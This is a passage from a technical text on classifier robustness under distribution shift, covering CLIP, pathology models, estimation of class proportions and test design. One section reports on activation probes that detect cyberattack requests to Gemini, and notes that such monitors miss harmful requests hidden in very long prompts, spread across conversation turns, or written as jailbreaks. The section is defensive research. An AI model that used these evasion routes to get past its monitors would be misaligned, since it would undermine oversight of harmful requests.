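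Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy expected from ordinary ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on the original data. If ordinary networks with 75% accuracy typically score 63% after the change, a network that falls from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

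To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of networks on these images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. The two sets had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP. The researchers then removed most of the language from training on YFCC, a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images. A network trained first on the images alone and then on simple labels taken from words in the captions scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed data. A CLIP network trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Different prompts and contrastive losses did not explain the robustness either, and earlier work had found that changing the size of the training set did not affect it when the kind of data stayed the same.

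Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and they attribute this effect to the distribution's diversity. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because their experiments did not isolate diversity. They replaced one source of images with another, which changes other properties of the data too.

Later studies controlled the training data more closely. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined CLIP's success on sketches, paintings and other renditions. It used a classifier to remove such images from a large web collection, leaving 57 million natural photographs. A CLIP network trained only on these photographs did significantly worse on renditions, so the original CLIP seems to have succeeded largely because its training data included many of them.

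*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) built training sets with chosen combinations of domains and classes, and found that a network must train on a variety of domains to handle a new one. It also found that when a network had seen a domain with only some classes, it could do worse on the missing combinations than if the domain had been entirely new, possibly because it learns to associate the domain with the classes it has seen there. If so, a builder who adds pictures from a new camera should include every class, since adding only melanomas might teach the network to treat the camera as a sign of melanoma.

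Large-scale pretraining can also make older tests of how well models handle new domains uninformative. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports that on art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, averaged 97.0% without any training on the task, while the best tuned method averaged 97.2%. A good score on cartoons is weak evidence of how well a model will handle images from an unusual industrial scanner if such images were never on the web.

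### Tissue images from many hospitals

Pathology is a harder test because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Researchers now often build classifiers using features from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that their robustness varied widely.

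According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of nine of the ten models predicted the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. This is not necessarily a fault, since a network that recognises the scanner could correct for it. But the models made classification errors linked to the centre, confusing different tissues that came from the same place. Biological features outweighed those of the centre in just one model, and only marginally.

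In a second study in the same summary, Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Larger collections probably also come from more hospitals, so this doesn't show whether size or variety matters more. Standardising stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

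In 2026, researchers turned to fine-tuning existing models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten of them and evaluated robustness on images of 28 tissue classes from 34 centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains in both robustness and performance across several models. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining again, but builders still need to test the fine-tuned model at the hospital that will use it.

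### Short and long inputs in Gemini

Changes in text length are easy to anticipate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, here those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the model processes a prompt. The attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but users can also hide a request in a huge body of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

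| Probe and training data | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, short inputs only | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, short inputs only | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, short and long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Sliding windows, short inputs only | 3.03% | 1.23% |

A plain average over a long prompt gives a short request little weight, since 100 tokens make up only about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it can still miss a short request in a long prompt. Adding long examples to the training data almost completely solved this problem, but training then required 22 times the resources, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' fast memory.

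The sliding-window probe achieved nearly the same result without long training examples. It computes a weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score of a harmful request. The network's design thus builds in the invariance that one harmful passage makes the whole prompt harmful, however long the rest is.

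Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they give more chances for an accidental high score. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 1,000 windows would trigger one 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 windows would trigger one 59% of the time. One probe that was trained with attention and then switched to the highest-scoring single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

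Long training examples helped less with other changes. With them, the attention probe missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, down from 36%, and 3.3% of one set of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), up from 2.4%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad robustness takes both a suitable design and varied training data, but caution that many of their results have large error bars.

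## Estimating the class proportions after deployment

A few thousand scans from a clinic can show how common a disease is there, even if nobody has labelled them. A builder can therefore set the decision rule after deployment by estimating the class proportions from unlabelled cases at the new site and putting the estimate into the prior-correction formula. This can be repeated whenever the proportions change.

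### Correcting and averaging in turn

The prior correction needs the new class proportions. If the corrected probabilities were right, their average over the new images would equal those proportions. Saerens and colleagues use this circular relation to estimate the probabilities and the proportions together. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing, here the labels.

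1. Take the training proportions as the first guess.
2. Apply the prior correction to the network's probabilities for every new image, with the current guess as the new proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class over all the new images. These averages are the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The earlier diagnostic network, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, was trained on data that were half diseased. If it can only flag people or not, its calibrated probabilities of disease on such data are 83% for people it flags and 6% for the others. When it is used on 10,000 people, 2% of them diseased, it flags 2,150. The average of its original probabilities is 0.215 × 0.83 + 0.785 × 0.06, or about 22%, which becomes the new guess for the proportion diseased. The next guess is 14%, the tenth is 4.0%, and later guesses keep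 falling towards 2%. They converge slowly because a flag is weak evidence of disease. A few rounds are usually enough with a network that separates the classes well.

Each round increases the quantity

sum over images k of ln [ sum over classes of π(y) × p_train(y given x_k) / π_train(y) ]

where x_k is the k-th new image. Apart from a constant, this is the log-likelihood of the new images under proportions π. Alexandari and colleagues prove that it is concave in π, so the procedure can't get stuck on a lower peak.

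### Solving for the proportions from the network's answers

Lipton and colleagues work from the network's final answers instead. Under label shift, a fixed network makes each kind of mistake at the same rate everywhere, so

share of new images with answer i = sum over classes y of p(answer i given class y) × π_new(y)

The builder can count the left side at the new site and measure the error rates on labelled images held out from training. That leaves one equation for each class, with the new proportions as the unknowns. Lipton and colleagues solve for the importance weights w(y) = π_new(y) / π_train(y):

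w = C⁻¹ × u

Here C is the confusion matrix. Its entry C(i, y) is the share of held-out images that have answer i and true class y, and u(i) is the share of new images with answer i. A "soft" version computes both C and u by averaging the network's probabilities instead of counting its answers.

With two classes, the equation becomes

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

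For the 2,150 flags in 10,000 cases, this gives (0.215 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 2%, which is correct.

A small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot, though, because 1,960 of those flags are false alarms. Suppose specificity at the new site is really 0.78. The network then flags 190 diseased and 2,156 healthy people, and the formula gives a prevalence of 4.6% from these 2,346 flags. If specificity is 0.82, there are 1,954 flags and the estimate is −0.6%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, but a prevalence of zero would make every corrected probability of disease zero. EM does no better in this example. The network has only two possible outputs, so EM uses the same information as the formula and also ends at 4.6% in the first case and at zero in the second.

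### The number of cases an estimate needs

The estimate also has sampling error, even when the builder knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. For this network, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 0.55 percentage points with 10,000 new cases. With 500 cases it is 2.4 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless when the true prevalence is 2%.

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates from a finite sample. A specificity measured on 1,000 healthy held-out images adds an error of about 1.7 percentage points to the estimated prevalence, three times as much as the sampling error from 10,000 new cases. Reducing the first error to the size of the second would take about 9,000 healthy images.

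If doctors determined which of about 650 randomly chosen patients had the disease, the share who did would estimate prevalence as precisely as the network's flags on 10,000 people. This estimate would not depend on the network's error rates, and the doctors' diagnoses would also show whether those rates had changed. Estimating class proportions from unlabelled data makes most sense when reliable labels are very expensive or arrive months later, or when there are so many classes that a random sample would miss most of them.

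### Why calibration decides which method wins

EM assumes the network's probabilities are accurate, so any systematic bias in them carries over into the estimate. The confusion-matrix method measures the network's mistakes, including those due to bias, and corrects for them. Alexandari and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease.

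The table gives the median squared error of the estimated importance weights. The CIFAR rows are for severe random shifts. In the retina rows, the share of healthy eyes rises from 73% to 90%. The confusion-matrix figures are for the soft version.

| Data and method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with class constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EM | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 |
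| CIFAR-10, confusion matrix | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-100, EM | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, confusion matrix | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Retinas, EM | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Retinas, confusion matrix | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

Without calibration, EM is clearly worse in all three cases, except when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%, where it was ahead. Temperature scaling alone can leave the network giving too much probability to some classes overall. Adding a constant for each class, as Godau and colleagues did, removes that bias, and EM then does better in all three cases. The exception is mild shifts on CIFAR-100, where a regularised form of the confusion-matrix method remained slightly better when it had 10,000 images.

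A small change to EM also makes it less sensitive to bias. The prior correction divides by π_train(y), which most people would take from the training labels. Alexandari and colleagues instead use the network's average calibrated probability on held-out data. Suppose half the held-out images show disease but the network's probabilities average 55%. Dividing by 50% would make EM estimate a rise in disease even on data where nothing has changed. Dividing by 55% avoids this error.

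Calibration also matters for the confusion-matrix method, because the builder still has to use the estimate to adjust the network's probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues found that adjusting uncalibrated probabilities sometimes lowered accuracy.

On the retina photographs, calibrated EM raised accuracy by 4.6 points when 50% of the eyes were healthy and by 3.7 when 90% were. Uncalibrated EM gained about half as much. On CIFAR-10, the gain was nearly 6 points for severe shifts and under 1 for mild ones. The reported gains on CIFAR-100 are above 20 points even for mild shifts. The shift alone is far too small to explain gains that large, so part of them probably came from correcting some other fault in those networks.

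In their paper on incremental prior updates, Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, which depends less on calibration because it uses only the network's top label for each image. LEIP first accepts the labels of the images the network is most confident about and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining images in decreasing order of confidence, corrects the prediction for each using the count so far, and adds the new top label to the count. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all images using the final proportions. The paper reports consistently better estimates than EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

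Networks are nearly always right on those tasks, and LEIP assumes an accurate classifier. On the screening example, it would estimate that nobody has the disease. LEIP sets the size of its confident group by the lowest per-class recall, here 80%, and that group would consist almost entirely of people the network had not flagged. With so few diseased people in the count, the correction would change every remaining flag to "healthy". EM avoids this by adding up probabilities, so 100 people who each have an 8% chance of disease count as eight cases.

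### Proportions that keep moving

So far the new proportions have been unknown but constant. If they drift, old cases become misleading, and the builder has to decide how soon to discard them. Suppose prevalence at the screening site rises steadily from 2% to 4% over 10,000 cases. An estimate from the latest 1,000 cases lags the current prevalence by only 0.1 percentage points but has a standard error of 1.7 points. Using all 10,000 cuts the standard error to about 0.55 points but increases the lag to 1 point. The best compromise, a window of about 5,000 cases, still has a typical error of 0.9 points.

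Hu and Barria adapt EM to a stream in which the program sees each image once and then discards it. Their method keeps a running estimate of the proportions, treats it as if it summarised a certain number of earlier cases, and updates it with each new image's corrected probabilities. If that number is 1,000, one more image can move the estimate by about a thousandth. A larger number makes the estimate steadier but slower to change, and the builder has to choose it.

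They tested this version and a batch version on networks trained on imbalanced data. The table shows results for ImageNet-LT, where the test proportions had a 50:1 imbalance and were assigned to the classes at random. The middle column gives the KL divergence between the true and estimated proportions. MAPLS is an earlier method that also combines EM with a prior over the proportions, but adjusts the prior by a more rigid rule.

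| Method | Error of the estimate (KL) | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| Confusion matrix | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| MAPLS | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| Hu and Barria, batch | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| Hu and Barria, stream | 0.224 | 52.2% |

The stream version is slightly less accurate but uses much less memory and computation. However, a better estimate does not always lead to better decisions. On CIFAR-100 networks trained at a milder imbalance of 5:1, plain EM had twice the estimation error of the batch method (0.109 against 0.053) but slightly higher accuracy (68.5% against 68.3%).

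Although the method processes a stream of images, these tests held the class proportions fixed within each run, so they did not measure how well it tracks changing proportions. With fixed proportions, the estimate took about 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet-LT. A site that handles 50 images a day would need at least a month to collect 1,500 images.

A test with a moving target comes from Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*. The system, OBIL, handles two classes. It converts the network's output into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the input is in the rare class than in the common one, and which does not depend on the class proportions. With equal costs for both mistakes, it answers "rare" when

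likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / π

where π is the current estimate of the rare class's share. This threshold is about 32 when the share is 3% and about 7 when it is 12%. After each case, OBIL normally replaces the estimate with 95% of its old value plus 5% of a new signal, and caps the size of any single change.

In a simulation, the true share jumped from 3% to 12% after 500 cases and then slowly declined. OBIL's estimate caught up in about 30 to 50 cases. This fits its decay factor of 0.95 per case, which leaves 21% of the gap after 30 cases and 8% after 50. But giving recent cases this much weight also makes the estimate noisier. The average effectively uses only about 39 cases, so even with perfect labels, and ignoring the cap, an estimate of 12% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

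OBIL also outperformed a confusion-matrix correction on small tables of data. The F1 scores below come from test sets where the rare class was about four times rarer or four times more common than in training.

| Method | Yeast proteins, rarer | Yeast proteins, more common | Mammography, rarer | Mammography, more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
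| OBIL | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Much of OBIL's lead may come from averaging five networks rather than from tracking. In Alsulaimawi's test on the yeast data with the rare class more common, using a single network lowered OBIL's score from 0.63 to 0.57. The confusion-matrix method scored 0.56.

The signal OBIL learns from is a bigger worry. Part of it, 40% in these experiments, is the share of the last 100 cases with a likelihood ratio above 1. Alsulaimawi includes this share because it does not depend on the current estimate, which keeps errors in the estimate from reinforcing themselves. But the share can be far from the prevalence. For the screening network at 2% prevalence, it would be 21.5%, since every flagged person has a ratio above 1. This part alone would contribute 8.6 percentage points to the signal (40% of 21.5%), so the estimate could never settle near 2%. OBIL should do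 much better when the network seldom gives a false alarm, but a builder would be wise to replace this part of the signal with the confusion-matrix formula.

OBIL also depends on good calibration. Alsulaimawi reports that it clearly outperforms the confusion-matrix method when the expected calibration error is below 0.10, but loses that advantage at about 0.20. Above 0.25, it does worse than a network trained with SMOTE that never adapts. Alsulaimawi recommends checking that the error is below 0.05 before turning on the adjustment, and advises against this kind of running average when the class share moves by more than 10 percentage points per case, which in practice would be a sudden jump. All the experiments used simulated shifts in tabular data with two classes, so OBIL's value for image networks is unknown.

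### Three classifiers tuned to different mixes

With 1,000 classes, estimating each class's proportion from unlabelled images is difficult. *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhang, Hooi and colleagues, 2021) introduces SADE, a system that avoids this estimation. SADE trains three classifiers, called experts, each for a different class mix, and then uses unlabelled images only to decide how much weight to give each one.

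The experts share most of the feature extractor and differ in their loss. The forward expert uses ordinary cross-entropy, so it suits the training proportions. The uniform expert uses balanced softmax, which suits equal proportions. The backward expert is for data in which the rare classes have become the common ones. Its loss applies cross-entropy to

z_y + ln π_train(y) − λ × ln π_reversed(y)

where π_reversed gives the rarest class the share of the commonest, the second rarest the share of the second commonest, and so on. With λ = 1, this is the logit-adjusted loss with the reversed mix as its target. On ImageNet-LT, Zhang and colleagues used λ = 2, which pushes the expert even further towards the rare classes.

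At the new site, SADE adds up the experts' logits with weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 that sum to one. To choose the weights, it makes two randomly distorted copies of each unlabelled image, for example with different crops and colours, and computes the combined probabilities for both. It then adjusts the weights so that the two sets agree as closely as possible on average over the images. The rest of the network stays frozen.

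This works because an expert's predictions are more consistent on the classes it is good at. On ImageNet-LT, the similarity between the forward expert's predictions for two copies of the same image was 0.60 on common classes and 0.43 on rare ones. For the backward expert, it was 0.52 and 0.58. If most of the new images come from rare classes, giving the backward expert more weight therefore increases agreement. The weights SADE learned follow this pattern. When the test classes were imbalanced 50:1 in the same order as in training, the weights were 0.52 for the forward expert, 0.35 for the uniform one and 0.13 for the backward one. With the order reversed, they were 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56, and on balanced data all three were about a third.

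The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet-LT as the class proportions in the test set shift from the same order as in training to the reverse order. LADE is a single network that receives the true test proportions and adjusts its logits to them, while RIDE is an earlier ensemble whose members are all designed for equal proportions.

| Test proportions | Standard training | Balanced softmax | LADE, true proportions given | RIDE | SADE, equal weights | SADE |
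|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:1, same order as training | 66.1% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| 10:1, same order | 60.3% | 59.5% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| Balanced | 48.0% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 56.3% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 10:1, reversed | 34.9% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 48.7% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| 50:1, reversed | 27.6% | 40.8% | 49.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 53.1% |

Standard training loses 38.5 points from the top row to the bottom, balanced softmax 22.4 and SADE 16.3. Standard training's recall on the rare classes stays at about 14% at every mix, as label shift implies.

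At the reversed 50:1 mix, SADE is 12.3 points ahead of balanced softmax. Combining three different experts provides 9.0 of those points without using any new images, and learning the experts' weights from new images adds the other 3.3. Giving LADE the true proportions raised its accuracy on the same mix from 40.7% to 49.2%, so a builder who knows the proportions should use them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using the same type of network and training setup for all. This makes the comparison fairer than one assembled from results in different papers. But developers usually know how to get the best results from their own method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

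They also tried other ways of adapting the three experts to unlabelled images. Estimating the proportions with the confusion-matrix method and correcting for them raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.1% when the classes common in training were also common in the test data. It lowered accuracy from 49.8% to 36.8% on the reversed mix, and by 5.5 points on balanced data, where there was nothing to gain. This pattern suggests that the estimate stayed close to the training proportions whatever the real ones were. One likely reason is that a confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries, and there are too few images of the rare classes to estimate them all reliably. Two methods that fine-tune the network on its own predictions also lowered accuracy on the reversed mix, to 42.4% and 45.7%.

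SADE is robust here partly because it estimates so little. Its three weights sum to one, so it estimates only two free numbers, whereas the confusion-matrix method estimates a thousand. Having so few weights also limits what SADE can adapt to. Its experts differ in how strongly they favour common or rare classes, so changing the weights mostly shifts the balance between those two groups. Learning the weights added 11.1 points when the test images came only from rare classes and 3.6 when they came only from common classes, but just 0.3 when they came only from the classes in between, which no expert specialises in. SADE has almost no way to respond if, for example, wolves become more common and foxes rarer, and both had the same number of training images.

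### When to adjust and when to leave the network alone

Decisions can stay accurate with a rough estimate of the class proportions, but probabilities are much more sensitive to errors in it. In the blood-test example from the section on worst-case training, at a true prevalence of 2%, the cut-off tuned to 2% is 98.2% accurate. The cut-off tuned to a mistaken estimate of 4.6%, more than twice the true figure, is still 98.0% accurate, compared with 94.8% for the fixed cut-off that guards against every prevalence up to 20%. In the earlier screening example, the same mistake would raise the corrected probability from 0.075 to 0.16. The estimate therefore has to be far better when a doctor reads the probability than when a program only sorts people into two groups.

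Adjustment is therefore most attractive when the proportions could end up far from any single planned value, the network is calibrated, and cases arrive quickly compared with the speed of the change. Suppose a clinic screens 20 people a day with the network from the earlier example. If an outbreak raises prevalence from 2% to 20%, ten days of cases give an estimate with a standard error of 4.5 points, which is precise enough to detect the rise and respond. If prevalence rises only from 2% to 3%, measuring the rise to within half a point takes about 12,000 cases, or 20 months, and by then prevalence may have changed again. For small changes at small sites, a fixed network tuned to the planned range is the better choice.

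Sometimes there is no data to adjust with. The first patients at a new site need answers before anyone can estimate the class proportions there, and a portable device may keep no record of past cases. A fast running average can also make predictions worse if the stream mixes different populations. If a hospital uses one network for referred patients in the morning and routine screening in the afternoon, the estimate will still reflect the previous session's patients at the start of each session and take time to adjust. The hospital knows which clinic each patient is attending, so it can keep a separate estimate for each clinic.

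The two designs are also easy to combine. A builder can start with constants tuned to the range in the shift statement, adjust them only as evidence accumulates, and always keep the estimate within that range. In the case where a specificity of 0.82 produced an estimate of −0.6%, a lower limit of 1% would have given each flagged person a probability of disease of about 5% instead of zero.

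## Testing whether accuracy holds across the planned changes

The shift statement lists the changes a network has to withstand, so it can also serve as the test plan. The builder works through five steps:

1. Hold out all the data from at least one site, or from the most recent months, and keep them out of training and tuning.
2. Measure the recall for each class on the held-out data, with a confidence interval.
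3. Use these recalls to compute accuracy over the whole stated range of class proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each planned input condition, such as each camera.
5. Compare the results with a pass mark written down before the test.

If the network also needs a new cut-off at the site, *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the network first and then using two groups of cases with no patients in common. The builder uses one group to recalibrate the outputs and choose a cut-off that meets a preset sensitivity target, and the other for a single final test. Anyone who changes the network after a failed test needs fresh cases for the next one, because repeated attempts on the same cases will eventually produce a pass by luck.

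### What a random split can hide

Many developers test on a random sample of their own images instead. The test images then come from the same machines as the training images, and often from the same patients. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, compared a random split with a harder test. They used 6,746 endoscopy images of the digestive tract and trained networks to tell abnormal findings from normal anatomy. For the harder test, they trained on the 837 images with the most common pixel dimensions and tested on the 5,909 images of other sizes.

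The table includes the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Measure | Random split | Change of resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Sensitivity | 94.5% | 41.7% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 87.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.015 | 0.172 |

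The networks missed over half of the abnormal images after the change, even though their training included images randomly shrunk and enlarged again to prepare for it. Recalibrating on some of the new images cut the calibration error to 0.036 but left the AUC the same, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change their order.

Resolution alone probably did not cause the whole drop. The random split left about 5,400 images for training and validation, over six times as many as the other test. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues also warn that resolution may be linked to anatomy or type of disease, and their counts suggest that it was. All 1,028 polyps in the collection seem to have been in the test set, so the networks were trained without any. Only about 170 of the 837 training images were abnormal, and most of those showed esophagitis. To measure the effect of a new endoscope,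 a builder should therefore compare the same kinds of findings, in similar numbers, on both machines.

### Accuracy across the stated range

In the melanoma example, the builder expects melanomas to make up 5% to 25% of cases and requires a sensitivity of at least 85% with each camera. Suppose the builder also requires an accuracy of at least 80% across that range, and counts each minimum as met only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above it. The invented results below come from a held-out hospital that uses both cameras.

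| Measure | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 360 of 400 | 88 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% (87% to 93%) | 88% (80% to 93%) |
| Benign moles correct | 712 of 800 | 240 of 300 |
| Specificity | 89% (87% to 91%) | 80% (75% to 84%) |
| Accuracy at 5% melanoma | 89% (87% to 91%) | 80% (76% to 85%) |
| Accuracy at 25% melanoma | 89% (87% to 91%) | 82% (78% to 86%) |

Camera A passes. Camera B's measured values are all above the marks, but their intervals extend below the marks, so the builder needs more cases or a better network before promising anything for that camera.

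The accuracies come from weighting the two recalls by the class proportions. If SE is the standard error of each recall and π is the share of melanoma, then

SE(accuracy)² = π² × SE(sensitivity)² + (1 − π)² × SE(specificity)²

At 5% melanoma, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If many patients contribute several images, the errors are not independent, so the builder should estimate the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole patients (bootstrapping).

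With a fixed decision rule, accuracy is always lowest at one end of the range. If the builder plans to correct the outputs for each site's class proportions, the recalls change with the proportions, and accuracy can be lowest between the two ends. The test then has to apply the correction at several points in the range and measure the recalls at each. If the system will estimate the proportions itself, the test should include that step.

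Other metrics require rescaling the table of right and wrong answers, which *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) calls prevalence scaling. If 5% of camera B's 400 cases were melanoma, its 100 melanomas would count as 20 and its 300 benign moles as 380. The rescaled table has 17.6 detected melanomas and 76 false alarms, so the network's precision is 19%.

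A builder who wants a single figure for comparing networks can average accuracy over the planned range of prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower and an upper limit for prevalence and averages accuracy evenly over the log odds between them. For a range of 5% to 25%, half the weight falls on prevalences below 11.7%. The formula can count some kinds of mistake more heavily than others. It assumes that somebody corrects the outputs at each prevalence, so it suits networks designed for that correction. An average can hide a failure at one end of the range, so it can't replace the pass mark.

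### Which metrics change with the class proportions

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its probabilities are calibrated for a population in which half the people are ill. The table shows what happens under pure label shift if nobody adjusts the test.

| Metric | 50% ill | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
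| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 score | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Label shift doesn't change both classes' recalls, so it doesn't change balanced accuracy, which is their average. AUC also stays the same because it is calculated from pairs of one ill and one healthy person, however many there are of each. Godau and colleagues confirmed on their medical images that balanced accuracy and AUC stayed stable up to an imbalance of 10:1. If any of these four measures differs between two sites by more than chance would explain, something other than the class proportions has changed.

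Precision falls sharply, as in the earlier screening example. The test still gives everyone it flags a 95% probability of being ill, but at 1% prevalence only 15% of them are. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* describes a real case of this problem. The share of benign nodules was 73.9% in the development data and 52.2% in the test data. Temperature scaling alone could not correct for the difference, but adding the prior correction reduced the calibration error.

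Average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, also depends on prevalence, because random scores earn an average precision about equal to it. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested networks that detect abnormal heart sounds on two new collections. On one, 20.5% of recordings were abnormal and the best network scored 0.412. On the other, 80% were abnormal and the worst network scored 0.686, which is higher than 0.412 but below the 0.80 or so that guessing would achieve.

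### A stable AUC with a useless cut-off

Shifting all the scores by the same amount does not change the AUC, but it does change the sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off. In the earlier blood-test example, readings average 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people, and a cut-off of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. Suppose a new laboratory's machine reads 2 units too high for everyone. The AUC is 0.92 on both machines because the order of the readings is the same. But on the new machine, the same cut-off flags 84% of healthy people, up from 16%.

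*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure in breast screening. The researchers set the cut-off of a cancer-detection network so that sensitivity equalled specificity on one maker's scanner, then tested the network on three others. The network maintained its AUC on all three, but on one of them Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. Realigning the scores raised it to 0.651.

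The realignment adjusts the new scanner's scores so that their distribution matches the original scanner's. It needs no labels, and 250 cases were enough. On the other two scanners, the index was already about 0.6 and realignment left it almost unchanged. The method requires care if prevalence may also change, because matching the distributions would also remove a real rise in the number of high scores.

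Flores and colleagues raise a more theoretical objection to AUC. They show that, for a calibrated network, AUC is closely related to accuracy averaged over many class proportions. But the network's own scores determine how much weight each proportion gets, so comparing two networks by AUC may weight the proportions differently for each, and neither weighting need reflect the planned range.

### How many cases a test needs

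To measure recall to within a margin L with 95% confidence, the builder needs about

number of positive cases = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / L²

For a recall near 0.90 and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 positive cases. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* divides this number by the prevalence to get the total sample, which is about 19,200 randomly chosen people at 2% prevalence. Measuring a specificity of 0.90 with the same margin would take only about 390 people, since nearly everyone is healthy.

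The formula relies on an approximation and gives slightly too few cases. For the same recall and margin of error, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* lists 417 positive cases. Passing a test takes more cases than measuring recall. If the true recall is 90% and the lower end of the interval must be above 87%, a network tested on 384 positives passes about half the time. An 80% chance of passing requires about twice as many positives.

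Each planned condition needs its own positive cases, and a plan based on averages can leave some conditions with too few. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a study of a test for many viruses and bacteria at once. The study was planned for an average prevalence of 10% per target, but a virus carried by 1% of patients would provide only about 15 positives in the 1,482 usable samples. The protocol therefore allowed the researchers to add stored and artificially prepared samples for the rare targets.

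Small groups also make the worst result look worse than it is. Suppose a network has a true recall of 90% in each of 20 subgroups, and the builder tests it on 100 positive cases from each. The lowest of the 20 measured recalls will typically be around 84% by chance. A builder judging a network by its worst subgroup should therefore use larger samples or confirm the result on new cases.

### Enriched test sets

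A builder can collect 384 known patients from records and a similar number of healthy people instead of testing 19,200 random people. Under label shift, the recall for each class is the same on this test set as in the clinic, and the builder can use these recalls to compute accuracy and precision at 2% prevalence.

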